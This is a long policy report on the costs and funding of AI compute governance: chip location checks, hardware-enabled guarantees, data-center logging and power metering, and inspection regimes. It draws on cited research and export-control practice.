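# Who Pays for Monitoring AI Compute: The Costs of Chip Features, Data-Center Monitoring and Inspections

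## What has to be paid for and who could pay

Compute monitoring means checking where AI chips are and what people do with them. AI chips are high-end processors, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, that companies use to train or run large AI models, and compute is the processing capacity they supply. The United States restricts exports of the most capable chips, especially to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for checking whether exported chips stay where the rules allow. Researchers have proposed much wider checks that would let rival states verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development.

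A rule about AI could apply to chips, data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects, while people can copy data and algorithms in seconds and nobody can count the copies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons for starting with chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes much the same case. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, needs a great deal of compute. Large clusters of chips are hard to overlook because they fill large buildings and draw a lot of power. A chip's owner can stop others from using it. Engineers can measure how much computing a chip does. Very few companies make the chips, and the Board says one of them, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

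That concentration helps more with monitoring new chips than chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips, and one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at a handful of factories could therefore log nearly every new chip. For chips already sold, the paper cites the research group Epoch AI, which identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large facilities, and it traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, so a determined search would surely find more. Even so, somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

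### Where a chip is and what it computes

Finding out where chips are is the easier job. An inspector can visit a data center and compare the chips' serial numbers with a register. A location check works remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The signed reply is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs.

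How ready these methods are depends on whom they have to stop. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think BIS and the chipmakers could have location checks working in about a year, and note that Nvidia is already developing the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the cheats are well-funded governments. They think secure on-chip location is at least two years away and would start with visits, which need no new technology. Visits can also fail. US prosecutors have accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of a scheme that, as Avellar and Grunewald recount it, used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China.

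None of this reveals what a chip is computing. The same rack in the same building can run a chatbot one day and help train a prohibited model the next. An auditor can at least estimate how much computation was done. Avellar and Grunewald calculate this by multiplying the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of chips. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of it for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Billing records and usage logs would be enough for this estimate, but nobody could tell from the total whether the customer had trained one very large model or fifty small ones.

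To check how chips were used, a verifier needs some kind of access to models, data and code, which are the owner's trade secrets and sometimes a state's military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks: confirming that the chips were used as the owner declared, accounting for all the remaining time on known chips, and ruling out hidden data centers. One way to test a declaration is to rerun samples of the work in a small data center that both sides trust, which they would first have to build. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

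*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on how chips are used work only on chips that somebody is already monitoring. Anyone who wants to know what chips compute must therefore also pay to find out where they are. Most published cost figures come from US export-control enforcement and cover only location, but a treaty would need both kinds of check. Those checks would have to work against opponents who, in Scher and Thiergart's scenario, might spend billions of dollars on evasion.

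### What has to be bought

A full system has four parts. The first is the features on the chip itself, such as firmware for location checks and protection for the secret key. The second is monitoring in the data center, which uses secure logs (records of a chip's or cluster's activity that nobody can alter later without detection) and equipment such as power meters, cameras and devices that tap the traffic between chips. Some of this equipment has to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. The third is the inspection teams, and the fourth is the body that keeps the register of chips, sends out the inspectors and deals with what they find.

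The costs of each part fall into four types:

| Part | One-off development | Cost per chip | Cost per site | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features on the chip | Firmware, security design, testing | Added components; refitting older chips | Little | Servers that time replies; updates |
| Secure logs and monitoring equipment | Designing devices and vetting them jointly | Sealed enclosures, where the design needs them | Taps, meters, cameras, installation | Storage and analysis, including a trusted data center |
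| Inspection teams | Training and procedures | Serial-number checks on a sample | Visits | Salaries and travel |
| The body that runs them | Setting up the register and rules | Registering each chip | Keeping site records | Staff, offices, legal work |

Developing a chip feature costs the same whether a thousand chips carry it or ten million, but running costs continue for as long as the feature is used. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on earlier work by Brass and Aarne, estimate that location checks would require under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers that time the replies. Over five years the servers would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million, which is most of the total. Both estimates cover only location checks, which don't show how the chips are used.

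Each dollar of cost per chip adds up to about $20 million across the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count. Costs per site depend on the size of the smallest data center the rules cover. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less compute, because more actors could then break an agreement. Much of that expense would be labor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring.

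Nobody has published a usable budget for checking how AI compute is used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification through hardware range from tens of millions of dollars, with two years to production at scale, to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues say that the cost of their own scheme, which is based on network equipment, is an unanswered question.

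### One chip's path, and where a charge could fall

Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC fabricates them, and a company such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo builds them into servers. A server may go straight to the customer, or it may pass through one of a few large distributors and then one of many small resellers, often in another country. It ends up with an operator, the company that runs the data center, whether or not that company owns the chips. The operator uses the chips itself or rents them to an AI developer, by the hour or under a long contract.

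A government could impose charges at nearly every step of the compute supply chain. It could bill the chip designer for each chip sold, or order the designer to build in a feature at its own expense. It could charge the server maker for fitting an enclosure. It could attach a fee to the export license, or require the importer to hire an export auditor, a government-accredited private firm that checks whether exported chips stay where they are allowed. Grunewald sets out the auditor idea in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Data-center operators could pay a fee per site, or bear the cost of equipment and record-keeping. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes the companies that rent out compute as record keepers and as verifiers of what their customers do. A developer could pay a surcharge on rented computing time, or a registration fee before a large training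 run.

Some of these points are better places to collect a charge than others. A charge on the designer or on TSMC would involve few companies and cover almost every new chip, but not the millions already in use. A charge on the operator could cover those older chips, but only if the operator disclosed them. Resellers are numerous, small and scattered, so collecting from them would be hard. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what resellers do unless they know of a plan to divert chips to a place or user that the rules do not allow. Some firms also combine these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, runs many of them in its own data centers and trains its own models on them, so a levy on sales would not apply to the chips it keeps.

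### Who gets the bill and who ends up poorer

Suppose a government charges a designer $100 for every AI chip it sells, and the designer raises its price by $60. Economists call the share of a seller's added cost that reaches buyers through higher prices the pass-through, which here is 60%. If the operator that buys the chip then recovers $30 by raising its rental prices, the designer bears $40 of the charge, the operator $30, and the developers who rent the chip $30, even though the government billed only the designer. The developers may in turn charge their own customers more. (The numbers are invented and leave out sales lost to higher prices.) The split depends largely on who has alternatives. Buyers have to accept the higher price if they have no other source of chips, but may refuse it if they can switch to another make of chip or to a data center in a country without the charge.

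Besides the expense, monitoring can cause delays and reduce available computing power. Avellar and Grunewald discuss random return requests, in which an owner must ship a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The owner loses the use of that chip in the meantime unless BIS lends a spare. Harack and colleagues list slower AI computation and delay among the drawbacks that states might accept in exchange for more certainty.

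Methods that look cheap for a government can likewise shift the cost to others. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, to cover all of the agency's work, not just AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to close the gap between the agency's duties and its resources. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit that found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor methods in which private companies do much of the work. This saves taxpayers money but moves the cost to exporters and importers and, through prices, to their customers.

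### Four payers and four tests

Chipmakers could pay a levy or build in the features at their own expense. The Chip Security Act, a US bill to require location verification on exported AI chips, would probably have them do the latter. Compute buyers and operators could pay through auditors' fees, equipment in their buildings or a surcharge on rented time. Host states, the countries where the data centers are located, could pay for domestic checks out of taxes. States could also jointly fund an international body, most likely through assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of its budget set by an agreed scale.

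Whoever pays, the funding has to be sufficient and reliable. A levy on new chips would raise the most money during a building boom, but inspectors still need to be paid during a slump.

The funding arrangement also has to leave inspectors free to report bad news about the people who fund them. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compares four ways in which a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers. Auditors the brand employed in-house did better audits and recorded more violations. Who hired the auditors seems to have affected what they recorded, though clothing factories differ from data centers and the brand was checking its suppliers rather than itself.

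Owners need a reason to declare their chips honestly. Avellar and Grunewald point out that audits of exporters' customer checks have a similar problem if exporters themselves must flag customers whose purchases cross a reporting threshold, since an exporter who dislikes scrutiny can choose not to flag them. A fee on each declared chip would make honest declaration less likely, because owners would save money on every chip they left off the register.

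The last test is fairness, between states and between firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would apply a reporting system only to large training runs at first, to avoid an undue burden on smaller entities. Fairness between states is harder when a country hosts data centers whose owners and customers are mostly foreign. If the host pays for the inspectors, its taxpayers cover a cost of mostly foreign business, but if only rich states pay, they may expect to run the inspectorate.

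No AI treaty with inspections exists, and diplomacy in November 2026 did not bring one visibly closer. The United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). A planned channel for Washington and Beijing to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposes any global regulation of AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). The evidence on costs and who pays them therefore comes from researchers' proposals, budget estimates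 and export-control practice, in which one government writes the rules and its own agency checks compliance.

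## The cost of features on the chip

### What today's chips can already do

Companies have already bought some of the hardware that monitoring needs, for other reasons. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, has a secret key fused into it during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It can then produce cryptographic evidence of its identity and software. Cloud companies use these features to reassure customers whose data sits on shared machines. The H100 also has counters that record how many calculations it performs, how much data it moves and how much power it draws.

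Adapting those existing counters would be the cheapest way to measure what chips do in AI training. Samar Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari would use them for domestic rules where operators cooperate.

The paper, which dates from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. The top rating goes to methods that already work, such as billing records, power monitoring and inspectors' visits, and none of them requires a new feature on the chip. "Near-term" means that engineers have work to do but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype. The features that involve the chip itself fall like this:

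| Rating | Feature | What it would check or control |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Location checks that run in software | Location |
| Requires R&D | Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Location |
| Requires R&D | Trustworthy meters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, off-switches | Use |
| Speculative | Limits on data exchange between chips, training runs that start only when several parties sign | Use |

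The feature closest to deployment shows only a chip's location. No one can yet price the features that would show what a chip computes, because none of them has a finished design.

### How a location check works

A location check relies on landmark servers, computers at known locations that time the chip's replies. The timing gives only a maximum distance. A server halves the round-trip time and assumes the signal traveled at the speed of light in fiber, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

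GPS would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals often fail to get through data-center walls. They are also easy to fake, and researchers once built the equipment to do it for about $200.

That figure comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They work through two hypothetical cases using real network timings. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. The chip must be within 933 kilometers of Osaka, which makes China implausible. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 kilometers.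 Much of China lies within that distance, so the timing cannot rule out that the chip is there, and somebody has to investigate.

Tokyo is about 400 kilometers from Osaka, so even the successful check gave a limit more than twice the true distance. Internet traffic takes detours, some of them very long. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A chip can therefore fail a check even when it is where its owner said it would be. Using several servers helps, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine their measurements into one estimated position.

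Cheats can make a chip's replies arrive later or sooner. Slower replies widen the circle, so IAPS suggests a hard limit, under which a chip that answers too late counts as uncleared. Faster private lines shrink the circle, but it will still contain the chip, because no signal in fiber can travel faster than 200 kilometers per millisecond. Radio or laser links could exceed that speed, so a cautious verifier could assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which would turn the 1,000-kilometer limit into 1,500. IAPS tried this with real timings and concluded that servers might then fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases. The stricter assumption would therefore add a great deal to the cost of investigations, though almost nothing to the cost of equipment.

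### The estimate of under $1 million

IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimate covers only location checks to show that chips are outside restricted countries such as China and Russia.

IAPS gives the arithmetic for its cost estimate in a footnote it calls "extremely tentative". Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-center fees and maintenance. The job is simple enough for off-the-shelf machines. IAPS thinks the world would need several dozen servers at most. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe could manage with several each because they are far from restricted countries. East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need more, with each server covering one major city or subregion.

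If "several dozen" servers means 36, setting them up would cost $54,000 to $108,000, and running them would cost $72,000 to $234,000 a year. The total after three years would be $270,000 to $810,000, and at the top of the range it would pass $1 million during the fourth year. The headline figure therefore fits the server costs but leaves very little for anything else, and IAPS doesn't estimate the cost of the firmware or the staff.

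Avellar and Grunewald give much higher figures for the same kind of check, though they attribute them to the 2024 paper. They allow nearly $1 million for firmware alone, but in the 2024 paper $1 million is the limit for the whole scheme. Their yearly cost for the servers is more than ten times the cost calculated from the 2024 paper's numbers.

| What has to be paid for | IAPS, 2024 | Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 |
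|---|---|---|
| Firmware for the chips | No separate price | Under $1 million |
| Setting up servers | $1,500–$3,000 each | No separate price |
| Running servers | $2,000–$6,500 each per year, several dozen servers | $2.5–$12.5 million per year for the network |
| Investigating failed checks | No price | No price |

A denser network would explain much of the gap. IAPS says that placing many servers close to where chips should be, with several sites in each city of interest, would make cheating harder. With four servers in each of 200 cities (the number of cities is invented), the 2024 unit costs give $1.6 million to $5.2 million a year, which overlaps with the newer range. The 2026 figures are the better starting point for budgeting location checks, because a scheme that relies on a few dozen servers would be easier to fool.

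### What changes with millions of chips

The servers could handle many more chips. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count checked in once a day, 36 servers would handle about 234 checks a second, or six or seven each. The number of servers depends on geography, so it would be nearly the same for ten thousand chips as for ten million. Even the 2026 estimate comes to between 12 and 62 cents per chip per year when spread over all 20.2 million chips.

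Firmware scales almost as well, since a company can write it once and copy it to every chip of the same design. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and the other designers would each have to write and test their own version. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for only about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

Staff costs would grow with the number of chips. If 1% of 20.2 million chips failed a check in a given year, there would be 202,000 failures to explain. Many would share a building and a cause, such as a change in network routing, so there would be far fewer investigations than failures. Investigating them would still require an organization, and neither estimate includes its cost. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers provide the firmware and servers, while BIS would ask exporters or owners to run the checks from time to time.

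Some chips would never respond to the servers because they have no network connection. These include chips in a crate or a warehouse, so the servers could not detect diversion during shipping. They also include working chips that their owners keep off the internet for security, as a military data center might.

The biggest risk to the estimate is that existing chips may be too easy to tamper with. An owner might reinstall firmware that predates the location check. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but Scher and Thiergart judge it probably too weak and say that new chips could be needed. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and their method reached up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.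 It would have to be nearly as accurate across 20 million chips, since misidentifying even one in a thousand would affect 20,000.

On-chip verification would become extremely expensive if neither firmware nor fingerprints could fix the problem. Baker and colleagues say that making it secure could mean replacing millions of insecure AI chips. Epoch gives the H100's 2022 price as $34,000, so replacing a million chips at that price would cost $34 billion. The true loss would be smaller, since computing power keeps getting cheaper and the old chips would have been retired eventually, but it would still be thousands of times the cost of the servers.

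How secure the checks must be depends on whom they are meant to stop. IAPS distinguishes companies that fear being caught, companies that will spend heavily to cheat in secret, and states that do not mind being caught. It thinks imperfect checks would deter the first group and probably the second. For the third, which it illustrates with treaty verification, it says the software or hardware would have to be provably secure. The estimate of under $1 million is therefore plausible for catching smugglers but should not be used in a treaty budget.

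### Hardware that could check how a chip is used

The most detailed proposal for on-chip verification of use is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing every AI chip and its memory in a protective enclosure with a second processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block it.

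The design could measure the computation used in a training run. Each chip's second processor would count the calculations that went into a result and attach the count when it sends the result to the next chip, whose second processor would add its own count. The final count would be the total for the whole training run. The owner could then prove to an inspector that the total was below an agreed limit without revealing the model, the data or even the exact total. The processors could also enforce the limit by refusing to combine results whose total count would exceed it.

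Sensors in the enclosure would check for tampering, since an owner could otherwise open the box. If they detected any, the system would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off.

A FlexHEG chip could also do location checks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding them would take less than a year once the rest existed. They also note that a strong enough FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, since the rules would hold wherever the chip was. A planner who budgets the full cost of both would therefore pay twice for some of the same protection.

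Software could in principle do part of the job without new hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI because of the volume of data involved.

### Research, redesign and parts

IFP proposes a three-year research program costing around $30 million, a little less than the price of 900 H100s in 2022. The money would fund a team to build a mature prototype and demonstrate it in realistic conditions, after which industry would take over. The budget would not cover putting the design into production or manufacturing chips for sale.

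None of the proposals gives a price for redesigning a commercial AI chip to work with the new parts. For the time required, Ansari cites an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would be widely deployed between 2032 and 2034. Ansari worries that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough to make this practical.

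Petrie and colleagues tried to limit redesign. Their second processor is a separate chip, so several chip designers could use the same one, and outsiders could examine it without access to Nvidia's secrets. Fuses that disable the AI chip would have to be built into it, which means changing its circuits. A heat-based mechanism could be added later, during packaging, but would complicate manufacturing and raise safety concerns.

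The only published figure for the cost of parts is for a prototype. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build one from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 per unit, most of which would go on the AI processor. The added parts must therefore cost less than $2,500. The builders did not intend the prototype to meet the full security requirements, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a version that could withstand attacks by a government's engineers. Petrie and colleagues expect the finished product's second processor to be cheap relative to the AI chip and see no major reason for the enclosure to be expensive, but they give no price for either.

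The enclosure's cost will depend a good deal on heat. An H100 can give off 700 watts from an area of about 820 square millimeters. Petrie and colleagues calculated that if this heat had to pass through a copper wall 2 centimeters thick, the temperature difference across the wall would be about 42°C (the heat flow per unit of area, multiplied by the thickness and divided by copper's conductivity). With the outside held at 20°C, the chip would be at 62°C, which is manageable. Later chips will run hotter, though, and the enclosure may need its own liquid cooling and heat exchanger. The enclosure also has to fit in existing racks and leave room for very fast data connections.

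Petrie, in separate work that Ansari reviews, proposes a design that needs no enclosure. It would scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which stops part of the circuit from working unless the block receives regular authorization. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Even if the chip's price rose in proportion, a $34,000 chip would cost $170 more. The blocks would be more exposed to physical attack than a processor in a sealed box, and no working version of the design exists.

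Testing has no price estimate either, though there is a standard to start from. IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices that meet the top level of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for security hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a similar certification could apply to the second processor. The existing tests would need adapting because an AI chip produces far more heat than those devices and has more connections, and its changing temperature could interfere with the tamper sensors. Several governments would then have to agree that the results were good enough. Petrie and colleagues say they don't know whether a state could defeat the best enclosures available today, or how much that would cost per chip.

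### Lost performance, false alarms and repairs

Owners buy AI chips for their speed, so a feature that slows a chip down makes it worth less to them, even if the feature's parts are free. Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all the traffic between chips would take around 3% of an H100's computing power. They multiply the 900 billion bytes leaving the chip each second by an assumed 60 operations to encrypt each byte, which gives 5.4 × 10^13 operations a second. The chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, so encryption would use 2.7% of its capacity.

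The estimate is meant to be right only to within about a factor of ten. The figure of 60 operations per byte came from Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude, and the calculation leaves out the work of checking that messages are authentic. But a chip with dedicated encryption circuits would lose much less speed. The H100 already has such circuits for its connection to the rest of the server, though not for its fastest links to other chips.

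A 3 percent loss of computing capacity would be worth about $1,000 per chip at the H100's 2022 price, or roughly $1 billion across a million chips. The loss could easily exceed the price of the second processor, and it would not appear in any government budget.

Encryption may be only part of the slowdown, because all of the AI chip's traffic would pass through the second processor, which could become a bottleneck. Ansari found no published study of how much this would reduce performance. Large training runs depend on thousands of chips exchanging data quickly, so even a short delay at each one could matter. Any estimate of the overhead is a lower limit until someone measures the effect on a real cluster.

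A false alarm would be worse than a slowdown because the system would destroy a working chip. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate, but if, hypothetically, one chip in a thousand were destroyed this way each year, the owner of a million chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth $34 million at the 2022 price. Engineers could make the sensors less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but a careful attacker would then be more likely to get past them.

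Putting several AI chips in one enclosure should save on parts, but it would make repairs more disruptive. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the chips in an enclosure also share one second processor. They think a larger enclosure would be quicker to design. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would need about 4,500 replacements a year. Technicians could swap chips as they do now if each had its own enclosure. With eight per enclosure, each repair would also put seven working chips out of use, or about 31,500 a year, and someone all sides trusted would have to reseal the enclosure.

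An enclosure that is only tamper-evident would be cheaper. It would probably need neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip, and Petrie and colleagues think manufacturers might be able to add such an enclosure to existing H100s. A false alarm would then lead to an inspection instead of a destroyed chip. But a broken seal is useful only if an inspector checks it, so part of the saving on hardware would be spent on salaries and travel.

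### How the fixed costs spread

Suppose development costs $100 million in total. That is $100 per chip if designers build the feature into one million chips, and $10 per chip if they build it into ten million. IFP's $30 million for research would add $3 per chip over ten million chips. At that scale, fixed costs would matter far less than a 3% loss of performance.

The cost per chip would be above average for companies that sell fewer chips. If each designer had to spend $100 million on its own version, the cost would be $1,000 per chip for a company that sold 100,000 chips and $10 per chip for one that sold ten million. Some of the cost could recur with new generations of chips. A standard second processor that every designer could use would reduce both the gap between companies and the recurring cost, which is a practical argument for paying for the research jointly and publishing the results.

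### Who has paid for the research

Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Two of the four people who wrote the 2024 FlexHEG report were also affiliated with ARIA. IFP's program would cost much more than a few reports. IFP suggests that the US government fund competing teams in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or that public or private donors set up a nonprofit for the purpose. IFP is requesting the $30 million, and no one has promised it.

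IFP argues that industry will not do the work on its own, at least not in time for the data centers now being built. No single company has the right mix of skills and incentives, and the benefits of security go largely to others. This argument is stronger for hardware that enforces rules than for location checks, which Nvidia is already developing. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes this as a response to US policymakers who demanded action against smuggling. Chipmakers also had a commercial reason to build in attestation, because cloud customers wanted privacy. A processor that can stop its owner from using a chip has no such obvious customer, so public or charitable money matters more for it.

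### The objection that monitoring makes chips less secure

Any feature that lets an outsider check or control a chip might also give an attacker a way in. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips that could give the United States access, and Nvidia denies that there are any. The danger is most obvious with off-switches. Someone who stole the keys that authorize chips to run, or found a way to set off many tamper alarms at once, might be able to shut down a country's data centers. A government that buys chips from a rival also has to consider that the rival could shut them down deliberately.

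This objection is weaker for a simple location check, because the chip can already sign messages about its identity and would only have to answer one more kind. It would not have to reveal the owner's data or accept commands. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, not as a tool for invasive monitoring. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that chipmakers could add location verification without weakening a chip's security. This reasoning would no longer hold if the manufacturer also disabled chips that failed the check, which IAPS discusses as a later option.

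FlexHEG is harder to justify because its hardware is meant to control what the chip does. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so that anyone could look for flaws, and would check randomly chosen chips against the design to see whether a factory had added anything. Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties, so no government could impose a change alone. The chip would never report to anyone without its owner's permission and could work without an internet connection. If later updates became too restrictive, owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules.

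These safeguards would cost money. One option is to use three second processors instead of one, each from a different manufacturer, and have them vote so that a single compromised processor could not decide the outcome. That would triple the number of second processors to buy, and Petrie and colleagues note that it might also give a saboteur more chances to interfere. Someone would also have to run the signing process for as long as the chips were in use, perhaps with a compulsory update every three months. The proposals don't estimate these costs. A design that rival governments could trust would surely cost more than one that a government imposed only on its own companies.

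Baker and colleagues doubt that on-chip verification can be made secure without a major effort. The same chip would have to run the AI system and check it, but companies design AI chips for speed. A hardware security expert whom Baker and colleagues consulted said it is "very difficult" to persuade manufacturers to give up performance for security. They allow that existing mechanisms may be secure enough, or that better ones could follow later. In the meantime, they suggest moving the checks off the AI chip to separate hardware, which engineers could design for security from the start and install in data centers already running.

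## The cost of secure logs and monitoring equipment in data centers

Cameras and seals would mainly help confirm where AI chips are. The other monitoring equipment that would sit outside the chip is for checking what the chips compute.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) laid the groundwork by proposing to log snapshots of AI models during training. A model is a huge list of numbers, called weights, that training keeps adjusting. At random moments, firmware would briefly pause a chip, copy the weights in its memory and compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if even one number changes. The owner would keep the copy, and inspectors would get the hash. If inspectors later asked for the copy, the owner could not substitute other weights, because the hash would not match.

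A snapshot does not show how the owner trained the model, so the owner would also keep a transcript of the training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular saves of the whole model (checkpoints). Inspectors would pick two neighboring checkpoints, repeat the training between them on a small set of chips that both sides trust, and check whether they got nearly the same weights. Even honest reruns differ slightly because of noise in the hardware. Shavit names three running costs: the pauses, the storage and the repeated training.

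An owner with something to hide might delete log entries. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a count of the signed records it has produced. If the count is 100 and the owner hands over 99 records, one is missing. However, an owner who can break the chip's security could also change the count.

To make costs easier to compare, all the site totals below use a single hypothetical data center with 100,000 AI chips, eight per server, at an illustrative price of $50,000 per chip. It has 12,500 servers and $5 billion worth of chips.

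### Cameras, seals and power meters

Cameras would show whether anyone removed chips after inspectors had counted them, and seals would show whether anyone had opened a server or a monitoring device. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install the cameras when they visit to count the chips. Baker and colleagues give no price for cameras or seals, but note that security cameras are already standard in data centers. Much of the extra expense would probably come from making the cameras tamper-evident and sending people to check them.

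A power meter on each server would record how many hours its chips were active, and the operator would have to account for those hours. For example, 1,000 chips running for a day provide 24,000 chip-hours. If the declared work should have taken 21,000, the operator would have to explain the other 3,000.

If an operator reports less computation than its chips could have done, it may have used the remaining capacity for a secret job, or its software may just be inefficient. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip can use from less than 1% to around 90% of its peak capacity, depending on the work, the hardware and the code. Inspectors will accuse honest operators if they expect too much efficiency, and leave room for hidden work if they expect too little. Baker and colleagues suggest giving slower operators technical help to reach the expected efficiency, which would add another cost.

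The number of meters depends on how precise the readings have to be. A few standard electricity meters could cover the whole building, but their readings would include the electricity used by cooling and network equipment. To measure each AI chip separately, engineers might have to redesign the server to fit a device between the chip and its power supply. We don't have a price for the meters, but every $100 of meter price would add $1.25 million to the cost of the illustrative site with one meter per server, or $10 million with one per chip.

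Power readings might also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work well against a government determined to cheat, though they think temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record the power pattern of each known job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies the problem using measurements from an Nvidia H200, a data-center chip, taken with current sensors from the company Amodo Design. These laboratory measurements cover only one model of chip and don't show whether the method would work with thousands of sealed meters in a working data center.

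Some sites could avoid much of this monitoring by giving up the ability to train large models. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. The owner would mainly lose flexibility, so this would suit a data center that only serves existing models to customers.

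### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete recent design for a traffic recorder. The device would sit where the data center connects to the outside world and hash everything that goes in or out. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator stored the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where chips would rerun the work.

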